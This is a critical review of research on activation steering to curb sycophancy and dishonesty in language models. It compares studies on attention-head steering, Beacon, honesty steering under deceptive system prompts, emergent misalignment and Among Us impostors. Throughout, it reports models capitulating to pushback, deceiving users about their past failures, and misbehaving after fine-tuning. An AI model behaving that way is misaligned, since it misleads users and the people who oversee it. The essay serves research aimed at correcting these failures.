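More selective steering might do less damage. Each attention step consists of several heads, which work in parallel and bring in different information from earlier tokens. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared steering a small set of heads with steering the residual stream or the feed-forward networks. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied with doubts such as "are you sure?". The models answered in free text, but GPT-4o marked every answer correct or incorrect against a list of accepted answers, so the test works much like one with fixed answers.

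The steering vector was the weights of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the activations whether an exchange is sycophantic. In the table, a wrong switch means the model replaced a correct first answer with an incorrect one. The prompt was an instruction to stay truthful and not to agree with incorrect statements.

| Intervention | Gemma: wrong switches | Gemma: correct after challenge | Llama: wrong switches | Llama: correct after challenge |
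|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| Truthful prompt | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Random vector in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Probe vector in residual stream | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |
| Probe vector in feed-forward networks | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
| Probe vector in heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. If the test set had 164 questions, which fits the percentages, Gemma's switches from a correct first answer to a wrong one fell from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, and Llama's fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84. Even for Llama, a random vector in the heads produced about a third of the reduction, and steering the residual stream did no better than that random vector.

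After the challenge, steered Gemma was right on 18 more questions than unsteered Gemma. Ten of those 18 came from correcting more wrong first answers, which is useful but is not resistance to pressure. Llama's whole gain came from keeping correct answers.

The only measure of capability is first-answer accuracy, before any challenge. Steering the heads barely changed it, from 52.4% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 51.8% to 51.2% in Llama. The prompt raised it to 62.8% in Gemma and 58.5% in Llama. After the challenge, prompted Llama was right almost as often as steered Llama, so steering's clear advantage was in how often the model switched answers.

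Genadi and colleagues also report rates of wrong switches on questions from MMLU and ARC. Steering the heads reduced the rate on MMLU from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama, where the prompt did slightly better, at 58.3%. On ARC, the rate fell from 52.4% to 51.5% in Gemma and from 53.4% to 46.7% in Llama. These rates are not capability scores, so they don't show whether steering made the models worse at MMLU or ARC.

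Cruder interventions did visibly degrade the model's output. Steering one feed-forward layer of Llama at a strength of −10 left its first-answer accuracy at 51.8%, but steering four layers reduced it to 41.5%. Steering several layers also produced repetitive text such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

### A fall to the guessing rate

The largest reductions come from Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. To each of 285 four-option MMLU questions, they added an invented expert who endorses a wrong answer. Each question appeared three times, once for each wrong option. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it matched the expert's claim. They tested five models with six prompt arrangements each, for a total of 30 configurations.

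To build a steering vector, they estimated how strongly each token in the prompt pushed the model towards its answer. They then blanked out the five most influential tokens, recorded how the activation changed, and averaged this change over up to 50 sycophantic cases. Steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations. The rate fell from 76.5% to 24.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in one single-expert arrangement, and from 96.1% to 25.1% for Llama 3.0 8B Instruct in a two-expert arrangement.

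Nguyen and colleagues did not measure capability after steering or report how often the steered models were right. This matters because a model guessing among four letters would match the expert 25% of the time. The lowest match rates for four of the five models fall between 24.3% and 25.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B gets no lower than 32.7%. Nguyen and colleagues note this convergence and suggest that steering moves the models into a similar state in which they largely stop deferring to authority.

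A model that had stopped deferring should do better than 25%, though. Suppose it ignores the expert and answers a share *a* of the questions correctly. Each wrong answer will match the expert's claim in one of the three versions of the question, so

sycophancy rate = (1 − a) ÷ 3

A model that is right 65% of the time would have a rate of about 12%. A rate of 24.3% implies the model is right only 27% of the time, which is close to guessing. The same 24.3% rate also appears in three configurations across two models, which would happen if the steered models chose the same letter every time.

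Other explanations are possible. For example, a model that deferred to the expert in 14% of cases, and otherwise answered with 65% accuracy, would also have a rate of about 24%. The best settings had rates as low as 13.3% during tuning, but this doesn't rule out guessing. Nguyen and colleagues tried 20 settings for each model on only 72 cases, and the lowest rate from 20 independent guessing runs of that size would be around 15%. They also chose the setting with the lowest sycophancy rate, with no penalty for wrong answers, so they could easily have selected a broken model.

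As printed, the steering formula adds the influence of the blanked-out tokens to the activation, where we would expect it to subtract that influence. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, disruption is the likelier explanation for the fall. Nguyen and colleagues already had the correct answers and the models' choices, so they could probably have settled the question by reporting accuracy.

### When a share rises as failures fall

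Percentages can also mislead when few failures are left. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions with two replies each, one principled and one sycophantic, and asked which was better. In one question, a manager asks whether to write a positive review for a colleague who did poor work during a divorce. The paper sorted the wrong choices into types, including emotional framing, where reassurance replaces analysis, and hedged sycophancy, where cautious wording avoids disagreement.

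Steering Llama 3.1 8B with one average vector raised its accuracy on 45 new questions from 55.56% to 64.44%, and using a separate vector for each of several clusters of errors raised it to 68.89%. Hedged sycophancy rose from 10.53% of failures to 26.67% with the average vector and 30.77% with the cluster vectors. This share can rise without any new hedging, because correcting other failures reduces the total. The percentages before steering fit 2 hedged failures out of 19. If the cluster vectors had corrected only other types of failure, those 2 would have made up 15% of the remaining 13, about half the reported share.

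Hedged failures rose from 2 to 4 (30.77% of 13 failures), while all other failures fell from 17 to 9. Steering may have replaced some open flattery with vaguer agreement, which is harder for users to notice, but two extra cases are weak evidence of that.

The table gives the counts for both methods.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct out of 45 | Emotional framing | Hedged sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25 | 12 | 2 |
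| One average vector | 29 | 7 | 4 |
| Vectors for clusters | 31 | 3 | 4 |

The counts for each failure type come from the published percentages, which fit totals of 19, 15 and 13 failures. The rows actually contain 20, 16 and 14 failures, so one failure in each row seems to lack a label.

All these changes are small in absolute terms. The average vector gained a net four questions, and even if steering corrected four answers and spoiled none, a change that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. On the same assumption, the cluster vectors' gain of six questions would arise about one time in 32. Pandey and colleagues also scored the steered model in an odd way. They averaged each reply's final logits over the entire vocabulary and counted the reply with the higher average as the model's choice. Since only the differences between logits affect the model's probabilities, this average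 can change when the probabilities have not. They acknowledge that this simple heuristic may not reflect which reply is more likely under the model.

Beacon's steering results don't include a test of general capability. They also don't measure fluency, because the models choose between prewritten replies. A model can score badly for reasons unrelated to its choice, because Beacon counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong. This is the main reason Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0% without steering.

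### A direction that disappeared on new questions

Pandey and colleagues built their vectors from 45 questions, and Nguyen and colleagues used at most 50 cases for each configuration. With so few examples and thousands of numbers in each activation, a direction can easily separate two groups by chance. Aamir and Bin Adil show that such a chance separation can look convincing.

Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered trivia questions and then faced four kinds of pushback, such as a user claiming expertise or being upset. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. The researchers tested whether a direction in the residual stream, read just before the model replied, could predict a switch. They compared replies to the same question under different kinds of pressure, so that the prediction could not rely on the question's topic.

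They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen switch scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen refusal to switch. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In a pilot with 52 replies from Qwen, the direction reached a seemingly strong 0.81 on the data used to find it. But it also scored between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer, which was suspicious because a real signal would probably be stronger in some layers than in others.

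Their validation protocol has four parts:

- They held out all the replies to one question, found the direction from the other questions, and scored the held-out replies. Replies to the same question are so similar that holding out one at a time would leak information.
- They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
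- They ran the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, between prompts with and without pushback.
- They set a pass mark of 0.70 in advance, and also required the score to beat the shuffled labels by two standard deviations.

In the Qwen pilot, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.53 on held-out questions. With the full data, the best held-out scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, so both failed. Qwen's score was just above its shuffled-label threshold, and Llama's was below. The control reached 1.00 in both models. As the Qwen sample grew from 52 to 355 replies, the score on the training data also fell, from 0.79 to 0.62 at the selected layer, as expected if the original signal was mostly overfitting.

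By contrast, Genadi and colleagues' residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate at one layer of Gemma, probably because their example exchanges include the model's second answer. Their probe could therefore detect a capitulation that was already in the text, while Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a sign of it before the model had written anything. The studies agree that residual-stream probes are a poor basis for steering this behaviour, and Aamir and Bin Adil note that attention heads may still work.

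The null result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Both models are tiny, and the control was very easy because prompts with pushback are longer and formatted differently. A perfect score on the control shows that the method can find a strong signal, but not that it would find a moderate one. Aamir and Bin Adil also ran no steering, because they planned to do so only if the vector passed their test. A vector that cannot predict which replies will switch might still make all replies less likely to switch. The result does undermine any claim to have found a sycophancy direction that rests on the same few examples used to find it.

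### What a single letter leaves out

A single-letter answer provides almost no evidence of a model's fluency. Researchers often compare only the permitted letters, so even a model that would have written nonsense gives a valid answer. Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, and chose the strengths using a separate set of questions. At a strength of 500, the Pacifist vector made the model repeat "the truth that is the truth". On a two-option test, such a model still picks A or B, and its sycophancy rate drifts towards 50%.

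A one-letter answer also gives little information about how steering affects long answers. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) argued that multiple-choice scoring fails to capture steering in open-ended text. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), however, found that averaging contrast pairs, the best method on most multiple-choice datasets, was also the best on most open-ended versions of them. But a method can keep its rank even if its side effects are much worse in open-ended text. Hundia and colleagues' shortcut for choosing layers worked almost as well for open-ended text, but their attempt to predict which individual answers steering would change did not carry over.

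Collapse is hardest to detect when a broken model and an ideal one would get the same score. In Kelkar and colleagues' test, unsteered Gemma 2 27B sided with the user about 60% of the time, and both the usual sycophancy vector and the Skeptic vector reduced this to about 50%. A model that ignored the user's opinion should score about 50%, but a model that always answered A would too, because every question appears with its options in both orders.

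Random vectors help distinguish these cases. On Gemma, they barely changed the model's preference for the sycophantic answer, while the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate vectors reduced it by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than the random average. On Qwen, random vectors also reduced the preference, and the same three role vectors reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more. Some of the role vectors' apparent precision on Qwen may therefore come from the model's general sensitivity to being disturbed. Researchers can check for this with little extra work by also reporting how often the steered model picks each letter, how much probability it gives to anything other than the permitted letters, and how accurately it answers questions that have a correct answer.

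## Open-ended answers and long conversations

Steering can make a model much more honest in free text while keeping its prose fluent, but the model may still get worse in other ways. In the main study of honesty steering, all three steering rules tested kept the prose coherent, but two made Llama-3.3-70B far worse at ordinary tasks. Strong steering can also make text false before it makes it ungrammatical.

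### Invented facts, then repetition

Summaries show this decline clearly, because a reader can check them against the source. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families as they summarised chats, news stories and scientific papers. Their vectors targeted topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. As a check on their automatic measures, they had GPT-5 mini score 250 summaries at each strength on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the scores for steering towards simpler language:

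| α | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A strength of 0.5 achieved the whole gain in simplicity with almost no loss of fluency. Raising the strength to 1.5 made the text no simpler and cut fluency to 0.69. Fluency fell by 0.05 between strengths 0 and 1 but by 0.53 between 0 and 2, which is about ten times as much. A quadratic loss would have grown only fourfold, so the small-α approximation understates the damage well before the text collapses.

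At lower strengths, models invented facts that suited the steering. One news story reported criticism of the airline Finnair, which had wrongly said that it did not fly over Ukraine. Steered towards positive sentiment, Llama 3.2 1B wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers. At higher strengths, models repeated words associated with the vector until the text made no sense.

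Braun and colleagues also counted how often 25 news summaries per setting contradicted their source. Llama 3.2 1B produced 4 contradictions without steering, 10 when steered towards negative sentiment at a strength of 1.5, and 9 when steered towards positive sentiment. For Llama 3.1 8B the counts were 1, 3 and 4. The samples are small, but the results fit a wider pattern in the study that larger models withstood steering better. Steering for readability caused fewer contradictions than steering for sentiment, probably because a model can simplify its wording without changing the story. Prompting the models for the same properties barely affected quality.

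Steering less often is one possible remedy. In a further test, the team did not steer tokens whose activations were already further towards the target than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened control over the text.

### Three steering rules

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by Niklas Herbster and colleagues, applies this selective approach to honesty. They made Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B dishonest with a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Each prompt gave the model a role and a past failure, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user then asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Omitting the failure counted as dishonesty. They built the steering vector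 from 50 scenarios and tested it on 112 others.

The team averaged the activations over each response and trained a simple classifier to separate honest responses from dishonest ones. The classifier supplies a direction for steering and also a boundary, the position along that direction where its verdict changes. They then compared three rules:

- The fixed rule adds the same vector to every token. This is uniform steering.
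- The target rule changes only tokens below the boundary, and moves them all to one chosen position on the honest side.
- The mirror rule also changes only tokens below the boundary, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from it. A token at position p, with the boundary at m, moves to p + 2α(m − p). When α = 1, it lands as far above the boundary as it began below it.

Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 2, the fixed rule adds 2, and the mirror rule uses α = 1. One token starts at −1, on the dishonest side, and another at +1, on the honest side.

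| Rule | Token at −1 moves to | Token at +1 moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +1 | +3 |
| Target | +2 | +1 (unchanged) |
| Mirror | +1 | +1 (unchanged) |

Only the fixed rule disturbs the token that was already on the honest side.

Herbster and colleagues chose much higher strengths than this for honesty on Llama. The mirror rule used α = 4, which would send the token at −1 to +7. The target lay 36 standard deviations above the average honest response. Averages over whole responses vary less than single tokens do, so this is less extreme than it sounds, but it still goes well beyond moving tokens into the normal range. These were also the highest strengths tested for both selective rules, so even stronger steering might have recovered more honesty.

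### Honesty under a dishonest prompt

A judging model, GPT-oss-120B, scored honesty and coherence separately from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Llama: honesty | Llama: coherence | Qwen: honesty | Qwen: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Dishonest prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Dishonest prompt, fixed rule | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Dishonest prompt, target rule | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
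| Dishonest prompt, mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

On Llama, steering raised honesty from 24 to between 62 and 77, with coherence of 87 to 89. The fixed and target rules recovered about three-quarters of the honesty that the dishonest prompt had removed. The mirror rule recovered a little over half on Llama and just over a third on Qwen.

Coherence was high partly because the team considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the honestly prompted model's coherence, then chose the most honest of them. The result therefore shows that a coherent and fairly honest setting exists, but not that steering usually preserves coherence. Each model also needs its own sweep to find such a setting, since the best layer was 26 of 80 in Llama and 32 of 64 in Qwen. The fixed rule was also the most sensitive to small changes in layer or strength.

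These scores come from steering every token, including the prompt's. When the team steered only the tokens Llama generated, honesty reached just 38 to 42. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing how the model processes the instruction to deceive. A commenter on Panickssery's first post had similarly suggested that the vector might merely reduce the influence of earlier text. If so, steering may help less when no instruction is causing the dishonesty.

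### Fluent answers, weaker abilities

Coherence scores of 87 to 89 barely reflected the losses on general tests. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the team's post about the study, reports how often a judging model rated Llama's steered answers above its unsteered ones on AlpacaEval. A win rate of 50% would mean that steering caused no loss.

| Rule on Llama | Gain in honesty | Loss on MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
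|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 51 points | about 13 points | about 9% |
| Target | 53 points | about 16 points | about 9% |
| Mirror | 38 points | about 3 points | about 42% |

Scores on MT-Bench, which tests two-part conversations, also fell under the fixed and target rules but stayed close to the unsteered model's under the mirror rule. Uniform steering thus did worse on all three capability tests. The mirror rule also made answers worse, since a 42% win rate on about 800 instructions is too far below 50% to be chance.

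The target rule was supposed to avoid this kind of damage, but it failed on Llama because it treated harmless text as dishonest. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest accounts of failures. A chemistry question is neither, but its activations may still lie near or below the classifier's boundary, and on Llama they often did. The rule then moved those activations a long way.

In the worked example, the target rule would move a neutral token at −0.1 by 2.1, while the mirror rule would move it by only 0.2, and only 0.8 even at α = 4. The mirror rule moves the tokens whose classification is most doubtful the least, which is sensible when the boundary may be in the wrong place.

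Neutral text does not always fall on the wrong side of the boundary. On Qwen, honesty steering with the target rule lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points. The team also gave both models system prompts telling them to dismiss people in distress, then steered them towards compassion. On Llama, this lowered the score by about 7 points under the fixed rule, 4 under the target rule and almost none under the mirror rule. A developer could check the boundary against ordinary prompts before deployment, but the team leaves open how best to set it. They estimate a roughly 40% chance that the method can run all the time without calibration and layer selection for each deployment.

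The mirror rule's advantage is partly due to its having a smaller effect. If the fixed rule's gain were proportional to α and its loss to α², weakening it until it gained only 38 points would reduce its MMLU loss to about 7 points. That is still twice the mirror rule's loss, so selectivity probably does help, though by less than the raw difference in MMLU loss.

The team found a similar pattern in a test on toxicity, which it had not used to develop the rules. At a strength of 3, the fixed rule raised Llama's score for avoiding abuse from 20 to 85, but Llama's AlpacaEval win rate was 6%. The selective rules reached scores of 83 and 79 and kept win rates of at least 44% at every strength tried. The comparison is slightly inexact because the team measured toxicity at layer 26 and AlpacaEval at layer 29.

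### Repetition over several turns

Damage can also build up during a conversation, since each steered answer becomes part of what the model reads next. Herbster and colleagues paired a steered copy of each model with an unsteered copy that played the user. In 20 five-turn conversations, the user questioned the model about a failure such as the Volkswagen emissions scandal, asking about a different concealed part each time. In 40 ten-turn conversations, the user was in distress and the model was steered toward compassion.

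Repetition was measured by counting the sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and the four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both counts rise in any long conversation, so a steered model is best compared with an unsteered model prompted to be honest or compassionate.

On Llama, all three rules kept the model honest and coherent over five turns. The fixed rule produced the most repetition and the target rule somewhat less, while the mirror rule stayed close to the honestly prompted model. Over ten turns, coherence declined under the fixed rule but not under the other two. Repetition within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn under the fixed rule, rose modestly under the target rule and stayed stable under the mirror rule.

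The longer conversations all concerned compassion, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from conversation length and how much from the behaviour. Ten turns is also short compared with many real conversations, and a problem that is still growing at the ninth turn may well be worse at the thirtieth.

### Honesty beyond the training scenarios

On the MASK benchmark, honesty steering raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule, 77.1% with the fixed rule and 75.5% with the mirror rule. Qwen's score rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. These are large gains on a test that was not used to build the vector. The mirror rule also performed much closer to the others than it had in the team's own scenarios. The gains were largest on questions about known or provided facts, and smaller on statistics.

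The study gives only honesty scores for MASK, although the benchmark can also measure accuracy. Given the target rule's 16-point loss on MMLU, Llama may have become more honest and less accurate at the same time.

MASK, like the training scenarios, uses prompts that push the model to lie. Two other tests resemble those scenarios less. In one, the team fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). The vector from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target rule and 74.6% with the mirror rule. But it only partly corrected the broader misbehaviour, reducing the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively. In the other test, the vector helped investigators uncover hidden behaviours in audits.

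The other test used Among Us, a game in which impostors must deceive the other players to win. Steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because, they say, neither rule measurably reduced capability. Their reasoning is fair, or nearly so, for the mirror rule. But the target rule had severely reduced Llama's general abilities, so some of the extra wins with that rule may be due to impostors playing badly.

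The study did not test sycophancy, which it lists as future work. Its results may apply to dishonest sycophancy, but they are much weaker evidence about flattery or agreement on matters of opinion. Sycophantic text could also fall on the honest side of the boundary, in which case neither selective rule would change it.

### Why another study found coherence of 49

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found that steering produced far worse text than prompting. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. Mean coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Mean relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

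Their choice of strengths probably explains much of the gap. They tried strengths from 1 to 20 and reported mean quality across all trials, including those at the top of the range, where coherence approached zero. A method that scored 90 at half its strengths and 10 at the other half would average 50, even though a developer could use only the settings that score 90. The coherence scores of 87 to 89 from Herbster and colleagues come from settings chosen because they passed a coherence test, so they aren't directly comparable to an average across all strengths.

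The average also depends on the choice of traits. The 50 behaviours included playing pirates, vegans and public figures such as Marie Curie, and steering was poor at supplying the knowledge that such roles need. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 on the intended trait, compared with 89.1 for prompting the same model. For the group of misaligned behaviours, which included sycophancy and deception, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4. The average therefore includes many tasks that steering handles poorly and that have little to do with honesty.

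Bas and Novak also steered towards sycophancy, not away from it, and used only layer 15 of a fairly small model. They acknowledge that searching several layers might have given better results.

Even so, their study is a useful warning about careless steering. Expression of a trait typically rose and then fell as steering strength increased, while coherence and relevance only fell. In their vegan persona example, vectors built from more contrast pairs could be applied more strongly, so a developer with little data may have a narrower range of usable strengths.

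### Comparing methods at equal coherence

A fairer approach is to adjust the methods until their text is equally coherent, then compare how much each one changed the behaviour. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) did this for sycophancy, evil and hallucination in *Steer Like the LLM*. Like Bas and Novak, they steered towards these unwanted traits.

They first measured how a prompt that asks for sycophancy changes a model's activations. The change was large at some tokens and barely present at others, a pattern that uniform steering cannot reproduce. They therefore trained a small function to set the steering strength for each token based on its activation, so that the steered activations resemble those of a successfully prompted model. They also trained a vector in the same way but applied it at a constant strength. The table gives the average trait score, out of 100, when each method steers one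 layer and coherence is 80.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, constant strength | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained vector, strength set for each token | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

Setting the steering strength for each token added 10 to 12 points in all three models. On the two Llama models, however, most of the improvement over the usual recipe came from training a better vector, so selective steering does not make up for a poor one.

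The size of the gains also depends on the coherence level. At the higher coherence that prompting achieved on Llama-3.2-3B, the usual recipe's score fell to 28.9 and the token-specific method's to 66.8. Any claim about how well steering works in free text should therefore include the coherence level.

### What a coherence score misses

Researchers usually get that coherence level from an LLM judge, whose instructions determine what counts as coherent. Heyman and Vandeputte told their judge that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100. Herbster and colleagues asked theirs to rate fluency, structure, grammar and relevance, but not truth. The invented Finnair praise could therefore score well on either scale.

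Their honesty score has a related gap, because the published scale doesn't deduct points for admitting to things that never happened. The judging model had the true account of the failure and rated answers from confident deception to full disclosure. Since steering for sentiment led models to invent facts that suited the sentiment, steering for honesty might lead them to invent confessions, and this test could miss it.

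The team checked its scores in two other ways. When the judging model compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time, it ranked the steering strengths in much the same order. This guards against an odd scoring scale, but not against the judging model's own biases. The team also measured how similar steered answers were in meaning to honest ones, and the similarity peaked at about the same layers that the judge rated best. This is better evidence because the similarity measure doesn't involve a judge.

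They also measured how unlikely the steered text was under the unsteered model with an honest prompt. For the selective rules on Llama, the text was least unlikely near the chosen strengths. On Qwen, text from the selective rules remained about as unlikely as the dishonest answers, so the check offers little support there.

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people of text steered towards emotions such as joy and fear. Comprehensibility fell as steering grew stronger. The model that wrote the text also rated its quality. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.776 with human ratings of quality, but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985.

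This supports using LLM judges to find the steering strength at which text starts to become incoherent. It is weaker evidence that they can detect subtler damage, since two raters' scores can correlate well if both notice incoherent text, even if they disagree about mildly steered answers. The study also asked people about emotion and comprehensibility, not whether the text was true. For honesty steering, human readers would need to check the answers against the facts, as Braun and colleagues did with 25 summaries per setting.

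## What else a steering vector changes

A steering vector that makes a model less sycophantic may just make it disagree more, even when the user is right. In the most direct test, steering removed most of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's sycophantic agreement but also made the model less willing to agree that the Earth is round. Better-built vectors can probably separate sycophantic agreement from agreement with true claims. But steering also changes behaviour with no obvious connection to the target, including political opinions and how readily a model refuses harmful requests.

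### Asking about both sides

Researchers usually test a sycophancy vector by counting how often the model agrees with users' opinions, and treat a fall in agreement as success. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, points out that three kinds of vector could produce the same fall. One would reduce only deference to the user. Another would make the model disagree with everything equally. A third would reduce agreement in general, but some kinds more than others.

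To distinguish deference from preference, Buchan put both sides of 25 topics to the model in separate conversations. If the model agrees that cats make better pets than dogs, and also that dogs make better pets than cats, it is deferring to the user. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so on this topic it was expressing a preference.

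The topics were six matters of taste, seven opinions on which training may have given the model a view, six common misconceptions and six established facts. Buchan prompted the model to answer as a friend in casual conversation, with a yes or no and an explanation. He collected 20 answers to each statement and called a topic sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Seven topics were sycophantic by this measure, and five of those were matters of taste.

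The steering vector was the average layer 8 activation before a disagreeing answer minus the average before an agreeing one, computed from some of the topics. The table shows how agreement changed at a steering strength of 2.

| Topics | Example | Change, first side | Change, second side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | Cats, or dogs, make better pets | −92% | −75% |
| Other opinions | Remote, or office, work is better | −65% | −25% |
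| Misconceptions | We use 10%, or most, of our brains | −24% | −20% |
| Established facts | The Earth is flat, or round | about 0 | −20% |

On the established facts, the unsteered model already rejected the false statements almost every time, so steering had little to correct. Its only effect was to make the model less likely to affirm the true statements. A test that used only the false statements would have missed this and made the vector look perfectly precise.

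Agreement fell by 88.9% from a baseline of 93.2% on the sycophantic topics, and by 14.3% from 95.7% on correct statements of fact. Buchan does not specify whether these are relative falls or percentage points. On either reading, the steered model still agreed with about four in five of the true statements, but with no more than about one in ten of the sycophantic ones. The vector therefore belongs to the third kind, because it reduces agreement in general but reduces sycophantic agreement much more. The gap between the two falls was 74.6% with this vector and only 7.3% with a random one, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the pattern.

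The size of the effect was also predictable. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. This rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the fall in agreement on the original topics, and the same formula predicted the falls on 12 new topics almost as well (0.84). The clearest exception was zoos. The unsteered model usually agreed both that zoos are unethical and that they are ethical, but steering reduced its agreement by only 24%, not the predicted 72%.

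### Why the loss on facts is 14.3% or 20%

The 20% fall in the table covers all six established facts. The 14.3% seems to leave out the fact that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the unsteered model agreed with only 55% of the time. The average baseline is 88.9% for all six facts, but 95.7% without that one, the same figure given with the 14.3%.

Leaving out the dinosaur statement makes sense because Buchan wanted to compare sycophantic and factual agreement from similar starting points. But the difference between the two figures implies that agreement with that statement fell by about half or more. If so, the loss was greatest on the fact the model was least sure of. One statement is very little evidence, but it would be worth testing whether steering reduces agreement more for facts the model is less sure of, since users are more likely to ask about less widely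 known facts than about the shape of the Earth.

Whether a 14.3% loss is acceptable depends on how often the model would otherwise be sycophantic. Suppose users make only two kinds of statement, a share p that the model would defer on and the rest true. If we treat the falls as percentage points, steering prevents 0.889p cases of deference and causes 0.143(1 − p) wrong disagreements. Steering at this strength therefore prevents more errors than it causes only if p is above about 14%, or one statement in seven. Counting the two errors as equally bad favors steering here, because agreeing with someone's taste in pets does less harm than disputing that the moon landing was real.

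### Strength and setting

Buchan repeated the test at strengths from 0 to 4. Sycophantic agreement fell below 50% by a strength of 0.5, to 33% at 1 and to 9% at 2. Agreement with the correct facts also fell, from a baseline of about 89% to 78% at a strength of 1 and 72% at 2. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 therefore raised the loss from about 11 points to 17, whereas in the simple theory the loss grows with the square of the strength and would have quadrupled. The exact shape is uncertain because each figure is based on only about 60 answers, but a developer can't assume that halving the strength would remove three-quarters of the loss.

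More than 88% of responses were valid at every strength up to 2, and their average length showed no steady decline. At a strength of 4, the valid share dropped below 68%. Buchan considers output coherent at the lower strengths and collapsed at 4. This is a reasonable rough guide, but a program decided whether each response meant yes or no mostly from its opening words, so a response could count as valid even if it later became incoherent.

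The results depended heavily on the prompt. Without steering, removing the instruction to act as a friend lowered agreement on three of the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5%. Steering at a strength of 1 then had almost no sycophancy to remove, but it cut agreement with three correct facts from 100% to 70%. With the friend instruction, the same steering had cut that agreement by only 3 points. This is a bad sign for leaving a vector on permanently, because it did more harm when there was little sycophancy to correct.

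The study is limited to one model, compressed to run on less memory, and one simple kind of vector. Buchan tried to repeat it on Mistral-7B-Instruct, but steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of specificity.

### Readable but not writable

If the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently, a vector should in principle be able to change one without changing the other. Buchan looked for such a difference by finding the directions along which each group of activations varied most, which define a smaller space, or subspace, within the full activation space. The sycophantic and factual subspaces scored 0.15 for similarity, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). Random divisions of the same activations scored 0.32 on average, so the real groups were more distinct than expected by chance.

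The steering vector, however, lay about equally in both subspaces. The ten main directions of the sycophantic group accounted for 31% of it, and those of the factual group for 33%. The two groups' activations were also similar in size and in how much they varied. None of this explains why steering affected one group so much more than the other. Buchan suspects that the difference arises later, as the model writes its answer. The paper concludes more broadly that researchers may be able to read a distinction from a model's activations without being able to change one side of it by adding a vector.

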